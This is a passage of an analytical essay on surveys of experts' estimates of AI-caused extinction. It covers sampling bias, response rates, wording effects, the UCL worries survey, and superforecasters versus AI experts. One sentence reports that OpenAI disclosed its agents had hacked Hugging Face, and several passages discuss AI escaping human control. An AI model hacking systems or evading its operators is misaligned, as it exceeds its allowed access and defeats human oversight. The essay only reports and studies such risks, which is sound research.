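Comparisons like these can't rule out the bias that critics care about most, which is that people's views on AI risk may affect whether they reply. Two professors of the same age, sex, country and citation count look identical in public records even if one fears extinction and the other finds the idea absurd. If people who find it absurd reply less often in every demographic group, the sample could match the field perfectly on all five traits that Grace and colleagues examined and still be more worried than the field as a whole.

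Together, the replies make a ratio of 4 hard to believe, but they don't rule out 1.4. If we remove all the enthusiasts (10.3%) and assume that 10% of non-respondents refused on principle, the concerned share comes to about 48%. The true median could easily be a little under 5%. Selection would have to be much stronger for concern about catastrophe to be the view of a tiny minority.

Uneven response rates distort changes between survey rounds less than levels in any one round. If concerned researchers were twice as likely as unconcerned ones to reply in every round, all the figures for concern would be too high, but a rise or fall would still show. The comparison becomes unreliable only if that ratio changes, which is possible after a year like 2023, when publicity may have made some sceptics keener to give their views and others tired of the subject.

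Larger payments could resolve much of this uncertainty. Grace has suggested paying some people far more than $50 and measuring the effect. Suppose the organisers picked 300 non-respondents at random, offered each $500, and got 180 replies. That would cost $90,000, roughly what Grace says the survey already spends on payments. The views of only 40% of the missing 85% would remain unknown, so the worst-case gap would shrink from 85 points to 34, plus some sampling error. More usefully, the organisers would have an estimate of what non-respondents think.

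### An audience that chose to come

A survey at a public Harvard lecture is an example of strong self-selection. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's anonymous answers before and after the talk. Kestin and Soares took the main extinction question from the AI Impacts survey, told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven probability ranges as answers.

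About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Before Soares spoke, their median answer was in the 40–60% band and their mean was about 50%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Some of that gap must come from the added assumption, the answer bands and more than two years of AI progress, but people who choose to spend an evening at a talk with that title are not a representative sample of any wider group.

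The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 93% agreed before the talk. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. The formula above gives a ratio of 5.7 for the first comparison and 20 for the second. The groups and dates differ, so these figures only illustrate how blatant the selection might have to be to produce a ratio above 4. An email that mentions "the future of AI progress" and offers $50 is a very different invitation from one to the talk.

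The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation and audience questions. In the conversation, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, put counterarguments to Soares. Afterwards the median answer was in the 60–80% band. The median could only move in large jumps because the answers came in bands. The mean rose by only 6 points, to 57%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher band, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

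The largest shift was among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, of whom 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to mean much. Since the study followed the same individuals, a change in the audience can't explain these shifts, but some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Another 40 people answered before the talk but not after it. If unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second survey, the study overstates how much people changed their minds.

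## Checking what the question asked

In October 2023, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. The following summer, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. The second result suggests much less concern than the first, but both could be accurate because the AI Impacts survey asked for a probability and the UCL team asked for a single greatest worry.

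Surveys of experts mostly ask them to estimate a probability, say whether they agree with a statement, or name their greatest worry. A probability shows how large someone thinks the risk is. Agreement shows only that they accept the statement, and a greatest worry shows which concern they rank first.

### Agreement with a statement

One survey team asked language-processing researchers whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about AI catastrophe. This is easier to answer than a request for a number, but agreement doesn't show how large a risk each person has in mind.

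Suppose the AI Impacts team had asked in 2023 whether AI poses "a serious risk" of an extremely bad outcome. If every respondent counted a 5% chance as serious, 58% would have agreed. With a threshold of 10%, 38% would have agreed, and with a threshold of 25%, about 10% would have. The same beliefs could have been reported as the view of a small minority or a clear majority, depending on how respondents interpreted "serious".

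Respondents can also agree that a problem matters without ranking it above others. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 58% said the problem Stuart Russell describes, in which AI follows requests too literally, was very important or among the most important in the field. Only 27% thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

Policy questions also differ in what they ask. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate while 38% chose a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted between the surveys, but the earlier question covered all AI progress and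 didn't offer stopping as an answer. Support for a slower pace also doesn't necessarily reflect concern about existential risk, since someone can want it because of jobs.

### The University College London survey

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team collected papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journals publish them. They found 165,226 authors and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The unpaid survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The respondents were a broader group than the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys, since the four categories include papers by people who apply AI in other sciences and by social scientists who study it.

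Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. These are some of the results:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
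| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth on the full list of worries, with about 126 answers, but even the most common worry appeared in barely a tenth of answers.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the categories. The team could have put an answer about humans losing control of AI under "alignment and control" and one about superintelligence under "advanced AI". The last four categories in the table, leaving out hype, add up to 10.4%. Some answers probably fell into more than one of them, so the combined share is between 4.0% and 10.4%. At the upper end, this group would be about as large as the one worried about malicious use.

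Adding everyone under "alignment and control" would overcount existential worry, because that category includes people who fear badly aligned systems making high-stakes decisions, which need not threaten humanity. On the other hand, a researcher who feared an AI-designed plague would probably have been counted under "malicious use". The 3.4% is the share of people who used the language of catastrophe or extinction, and the share who had an existential outcome in mind could be two or three times as large.

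In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of this sorting and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Karanam calls the 3% a corrective to media hype, but an incomplete picture because a larger group worried about alignment and control. Karanam also sees signs that the language of existential risk has spread beyond a Silicon Valley niche. The essay concludes that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about this threat. That goes too far, because the team asked respondents only for their greatest worry, and people can be concerned about several things.

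In the same survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so people who agreed may have had quite different machines in mind. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% and 10%, respectively.

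### The dispute over the response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%. In AI Impacts' FAQ on survey methods, Katja Grace puts it at 4%, next to 15% for her own 2023 survey. The two sides are counting different people:

- **Started the UCL survey:** 7,595 people, or 7.6% of those invited.
- **Finished it:** 5,318 people, or 5.3%.
- **Included in the analysis:** 4,260 people, or 4.3%.

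The 15% response rate for Grace's AI Impacts survey counts everyone who answered at least one question. It is probably fairest to compare only the people who finished, about 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. The UCL rate is much lower either way, but comparing 15% with 4% slightly overstates the gap.

Grace also objected that the UCL team had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys and had not been transparent about whom it chose to survey. In its 2026 paper, the team explains how it drew up the list of people to survey and says it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

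If the true share were 10% and not 3.4%, the odds formula used earlier for the AI Impacts survey implies that people who worry most about existential risk were less than a third as likely to reply as everyone else. That seems unlikely for people with strong feelings about AI. The choice of categories makes the 3% more uncertain than the response rate does.

### How 3% and 5% fit together

If the two samples were interchangeable, 58% of researchers would see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 3.4% would name existential risk as their greatest worry. Even if everyone in the second group also belonged to the first, only about one in seventeen of the first group would name existential risk as their greatest worry. With the broader count of 10.4%, that share would be between one in five and one in six.

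These views are consistent, because misinformation is already here, while most of these researchers consider extinction unlikely. The AI Impacts respondents showed the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, and 79% did for the manipulation of public opinion. The same sample gave extinction a median probability of 5%, so the contrast doesn't depend on who replied to which survey.

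Still, a 5% chance that everyone dies equals about 400 million expected deaths, and few people think deepfakes will do comparable harm. If researchers ranked their worries by probability times severity, far more than 3% of them should have named existential risk.

Most people don't rank worries that way, and tend to name what is close, likely or part of their own work. Some respondents may also have been thinking of a kind of disempowerment they consider less terrible than extinction. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. The remaining possibility is that some people who wrote "5%" didn't really mean a one-in-twenty chance.

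Of the five senses of "mainstream", the probability question measures belief and the UCL question is closer to measuring salience. By mid-2024, many researchers believed that AI poses some existential risk, but few had it foremost in mind. Both surveys are too old to show whether the incidents and resignations of 2026 changed that.

### Wording effects inside the AI Impacts survey

The AI Impacts control question covers only catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI. That is one part of the risk covered by the main extinction question, so answers to the control question should have been lower. But its median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, compared with 5% for the main question.

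Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but two randomly chosen groups should have had much the same views.

AI Impacts suggested two explanations in 2022: chance differences between the groups, and the representativeness heuristic, which is people's habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a picture in their heads. Machines escaping human control is a familiar story, but the phrase "future AI advances" doesn't bring any particular disaster to mind.

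The difference in the 2023 results is unlikely to be due to chance. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%, and the standard error of the 3.2-point difference is about 1.2 points. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, but with only about 150 people in each group, that result alone could have been luck.

The doubled median exaggerates the effect because so many people choose round numbers. But the three-point difference in means understates it, because the control question should have produced a lower mean than the question about total risk. If respondents thought that a quarter of the total risk came from people deliberately misusing AI, the mean on the control question should have been about 12%, and the wording would have added about seven points.

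The deadline in the hundred-year question had surprisingly little effect. The mean answer was 14.4%, close enough to the main question's 16.2% for chance to explain the difference. Perhaps respondents think nearly all the danger falls before the deadline. Or perhaps many of them answer the general question of whether AI might destroy humanity and pay little attention to the details.

Forecasts of human-level AI are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in what year it would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half how likely it was to be feasible by a given year. The first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. Forecasts for the automation of all occupations were about 70 years later than those for machines that beat humans at every task, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

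Effects this large are a reason to distrust the exact level of any single answer, but they matter less when comparing survey rounds that use the same wording.

### What "5%" means to people unused to small probabilities

The most extreme wording effect comes from a survey of college graduates. Ezra Karger and colleagues ran it alongside a 2022 tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, in which experts and proven forecasters estimated existential risks. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%.

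In a follow-up survey, Karger's team showed graduates from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier median of 2% (1 in 50).

The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that the smaller number was the graduates' true opinion. A percentage box may have raised answers, but one of the examples, the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, may have lowered them.

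If AI researchers reacted as strongly, their 5% would become about 1 in 12 million. Grace doubts that anything like this happened. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that a person who thought the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly represent tiny chances, and that the effect has been seen only once.

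The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. The graduates' median was 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other, so some of them must have given a figure well above a token 1% without firmly believing it. They probably had no number in mind until they saw the question's scale.

Grace's strongest evidence is that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't. If a little reflection usually reduced these estimates to almost nothing, the researchers who had reflected most should have given the lowest ones. However, people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to keep thinking about it, which would hide some of the reduction.

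Experts can give very small probabilities. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows results from a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

A "5%" from someone who rarely deals with small probabilities may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". About a fifth of respondents in 2023 gave 5% or slightly more on the overall-outcome question. If all of them meant something far smaller, the share who saw at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 38%, and the median would fall below 5%. The answers of the 38% who gave 10% or more are harder to explain this way, so that share is a safer measure of concern than the median.

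The AI Impacts team could test this in a future round by randomly assigning researchers to the percentage format, the 1-in-X format, or the 1-in-X format with examples. If all three groups gave similar answers, the problem would be confined to people without technical training.

### Whether the question creates the opinion

Some critics think asking for such probability estimates is a mistake. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticizes "p(doom)", the AI industry's slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction. She cites the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put it above 10% within the next decade. She argues that such a number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data supports. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge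 of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

The charge of hiding disagreement is fair against headlines that quote only the median, but less fair against the survey, since Grace and colleagues also published the spread of answers. Shendruk's point about data is harder to dispute. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that forecasters in this area get feedback on their accuracy only slowly. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by prominent figures from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and most of them must be badly wrong.

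Researchers' estimates can show how mainstream a concern is even if they are poor forecasts, but only if they reflect opinions the researchers held before the survey. The critics have a better case that the estimates fail this second condition. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, describes a "Heisenberg effect" in forecasting, in which people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to consider it.

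The AI Impacts results contain a hint of this. Even respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%. The survey's example of "very little" thought is "I can't remember thinking about this", so people who chose "very little" must have made up a probability on the spot.

One of Grace's two replies to the idea that such guesses are worthless is that even rough ones are enough to refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. This reply holds up fairly well against the Heisenberg effect, because respondents were free to write 0%. A quarter of them did so on the overall-outcome question in 2022, and surely many more would have in a field that found existential risk absurd.

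Her other reply is that policy always rests on guesses about the future. A government deciding whether to rush or restrain a technology must guess how harmful it will be, and without a survey it relies on the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise accepts that no objective probability is available but treats expert estimates as useful for setting priorities. This is a good reason to ask for probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the people who answered were worried before anyone asked.

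The UCL question has the advantage here because it never mentioned extinction. The 126 or so researchers who raised existential risk did so unprompted, so they were almost certainly worried about it already. But researchers could name only one worry, even if they had several serious ones.

A better survey would combine the two approaches, first asking people to list everything about AI that worries them and then asking for a probability. It would also repeat the probability question with the same people a few weeks later, since a number invented on the spot should change more than one that reflects a settled view.

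## Adding other groups of experts

Other groups of experts have answered questions about AI catastrophe, with headline results ranging from 0.38% to 77%. Much of this spread doesn't reflect disagreement, because some figures are probabilities and others are the share of people who agreed with a statement. Some of it also comes from who was asked. The rest is real disagreement, mainly between AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting.

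### How the choice of group affects the result

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from about 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. "Substantial" is vague, but the result suggests that some people in the field took the risk seriously long before ChatGPT.

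Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then asked much the same question about the overall outcome as the AI Impacts surveys, with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" as the worst option. The mean probability given to that option was 18% across all 170 respondents.

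That average combines answers from four groups, and they were widely split. The 115 respondents who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI put the probability of the worst outcome at about 22% on average. The other 55, who were members of a Greek AI association or among the world's most-cited AI authors, put it at about 7%. If Müller and Bostrom had surveyed only the last two groups, their headline figure would have been less than half as high.

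The conference-goers were also far more likely to reply. About half of those from the theory conference and 65% of those from the AGI conferences answered, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so these people knew who was asking. They call the conference-goers the "theoretical" groups, but also say that most people at the AGI conferences did technical work. It might be more accurate to describe both groups as people interested enough in human-level AI to travel to a meeting about it.

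AI safety leaders are an even more self-selected group. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, equal to the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who think the risk is close to zero rarely choose to lead an AI safety organisation, so the 25% doesn't measure how far concern has spread beyond the field.

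Natural language processing (NLP) is closer to an ordinary technical field. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

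The organisers advertised this survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, and anyone who saw it could take part. They kept only the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Americans made up 58% of these respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Because so few of the qualified people took part, self-selection is probably a bigger concern for the 36% figure than for the AI Impacts figures.

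In the survey, 46% of women agreed, a higher share than among respondents overall. Women were less likely than men to reply to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. If women in that wider field were also more worried, their lower response rate would have slightly reduced the AI Impacts figures.

Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. The paper therefore treats 36% as an underestimate of serious concern about AI's negative effects. That is reasonable for negative effects in general. But humanity could probably recover even from a nuclear war, so a milder statement would have been even further from existential risk.

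### Comparing answers to different questions

The same people can seem alarmed or relaxed depending on which outcome they are asked about. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of them current or former US government staff. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most respondents put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within fifty years below 1%.

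These answers needn't conflict, because an AI agent that evades its operators for a weekend might count as operating outside human control, and humanity would survive. Between the two extremes, 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Reporting only the 33% would make this group look far more worried about existential risk than it is.

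The survey team recruited through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111 of the 350 people invited took part, so the results may not represent the whole profession. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so a repeat might well produce higher figures.

Two estimates are directly comparable only if they have the same outcome, cause, deadline and assumptions, and the same kind of summary. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, while the 5% from the AI Impacts surveys is a median. The AI Impacts means for the same worst outcome were 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, so the gap is smaller when means are compared. The most-cited authors' mean of 8% in 2013 was almost the same as the 2023 AI Impacts mean, though only 29 of them answered and the two surveys defined human-level AI differently.

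The 36% figure for language-processing researchers can't go on the same scale, because it is a share of people and not a probability. The 38% of AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023 is also a share of people, but the two figures are comparable only if "plausible" means "at least 10%".

The safety leaders' 25% covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. Most of it presumably reflects risk from AI, given who answered, but we can't tell exactly how much. Several respondents also distinguished extinction from disempowerment, and one put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment.

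Definitions of "catastrophe" vary even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study of 272 experts from 37 countries in which a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level within five years. A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would qualify, so the result is almost no evidence of how likely the experts think extinction is.

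Questions about AI's overall effect don't measure existential concern either. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of great prosperity could give that answer. In a survey of 475 people for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which bears on when the danger might arrive rather than how bad it would be.

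Answers to different questions can sometimes still be compared, but only in one direction. A broad event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. So if one group gives the narrow event a higher probability than another group gives the broad one, the first group must be more worried. Rose Hadshar's summary for the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament gives an example. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave only 2.13% to a much broader outcome, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

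*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. Quoting either figure alone would give a misleading impression of what these experts believe.

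| Survey | Date | Group and sampling | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | People at AI theory and AGI conferences, invited by email | 115 | Probability of existential catastrophe, given human-level AI | Means of 18% and 24% |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Greek AI association and most-cited authors, invited by email | 55 | Same | Means of 6% and 8% |
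| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Language-processing authors, through open advertising | 327 | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
| Hadshar | June–October 2022 | AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 29 | Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median of 3% |
| Hadshar | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters in the same tournament | 88 | Same | Median of 0.38% |
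| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly conference authors, invited by email | 111 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Survey of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | People attending a summit on existential risk | 59 | Probability of extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median of 25% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | US national security practitioners, through professional networks | 111 | Probability of extinction from AI within 50 years | Most below 1% |

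Some important groups barely appear in these samples. Only 3% of the language-processing respondents, about ten people, were in China. That is too few to draw conclusions about Chinese researchers, who made up 9% of the professional association.

Surveys also include few staff of AI companies. Field found that people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 3.57 compared with 3.27 on a five-point scale. But the paper's percentages are consistent with only 14 industry respondents, who may not have worked at the companies building the most advanced systems. There is even less evidence on economists. An automated summary of early results from a Forecasting Research Institute panel describes only small differences between economists, computer scientists and industry professionals, and those results weren't about existential risk.

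### Superforecasters and AI experts

The clearest gap between two groups comes from the 2022 tournament, because both answered identical questions in the same months. Its definition of extinction included a fall in the world's population below 5,000 but not disempowerment, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the AI Impacts extinction questions. These are the medians Hadshar reports:

| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | More than 10% of humanity dead by 2100 |
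|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments.

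There is a good case for the superforecasters' lower numbers. They earned the title by forecasting accurately, while many AI risk experts entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters are also less exposed to the groupthink of a small profession. They start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning about the future. Killing everyone would also be extremely hard in practice, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down.

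The tournament's scoring gives this side some support. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates. The five best-scoring AI experts had a median extinction estimate of 0.24%, below that of the superforecasters as a whole. Karger and colleagues add that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. These people also made especially extreme forecasts for the long range, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong, but not for the short range.

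The experts can reply that a record on elections and economic indicators may not carry over to a new technology. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts across the four questions about AI progress whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to what happened and the experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%.

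Experts also answer the point about scoring by noting that superforecasters did better mainly because they predicted other superforecasters well, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. A small community that often discusses forecasts among themselves might do well on such a test without knowing more about the future. In response to the argument that change is slow, the experts prefer a different precedent, the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the continents. They expect something similar if AI becomes far more capable than people.

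The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress matters less than it might seem. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk. Someone could also badly underestimate the speed of AI progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

A follow-up survey suggests how much each side's estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters who took part had originally put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the experts had put it at 2%. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, their estimates of extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and 6%. So even if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would have been only half the experts' original one. Under the same assumption, the two groups'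 estimates of extinction by 2200 were proportionally much closer, at 3% and 7%. The follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause of extinction, which may have narrowed the gap a little.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find the source of the disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about existential risk. It asked them to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the best crux they found would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups on average.

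The two sides agreed on more than their risk estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned expert gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned experts put it at 40%. This broad category included extinction, large falls in population and widespread misery. But the concerned experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

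Readers of the results disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One commenter argued that if a complicated argument can't persuade smart people with good predictive records, it probably isn't good enough. They also thought the concerned side had more reason to be biased, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned side was bound to rely on longer arguments. That is a fair defence of their method, though a long argument with several uncertain steps is still more likely to be wrong at one of them.

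More recent forecasts suggest that superforecasters do take AI risks seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), conducted in May and June, they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from AI experts and 35% from the general public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts had also both given AI the largest share when dividing extra money and researchers among existential risks. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and how soon.

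The 2026 experts gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave 12% without specifying a speed. If everyone on the 2026 panel thinks rapid progress is the most dangerous case, the panel's median without a specified speed can't be above 10%. The panels had different members, so this isn't evidence that experts became less worried, but it doesn't suggest a surge in concern either.

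### Whether knowledge leads to concern

Some people think experts are unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments for concern. In the most direct attempt to check this, Field asked survey respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

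People who knew more about the concept were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, but familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

Learning the arguments might make people worried, or worried people might learn the arguments. The second must be part of the explanation, because about 9% of Field's respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those came from a safety fellowship. They know the vocabulary because of their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried.

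A small group like this can create most of a correlation by itself. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and everyone else about 3.3, a gap of 1.7 points. Suppose that they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity had no connection with concern among the other 91%. If the standard deviations were 1.3 for familiarity and 1.2 for agreement, the correlation across the whole sample would be

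−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.18

That is most of the −0.23 correlation. The two-point gap and the 1.3 are guesses, but Field could settle the question by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

Experiments are a better test of whether arguments change minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for years of familiarity.

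Participants in the 2023 collaboration put in far more time, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours on the project. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Ignorance can't explain why these sceptics weren't worried. However, the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the participants were probably harder to persuade than a typical AI researcher.

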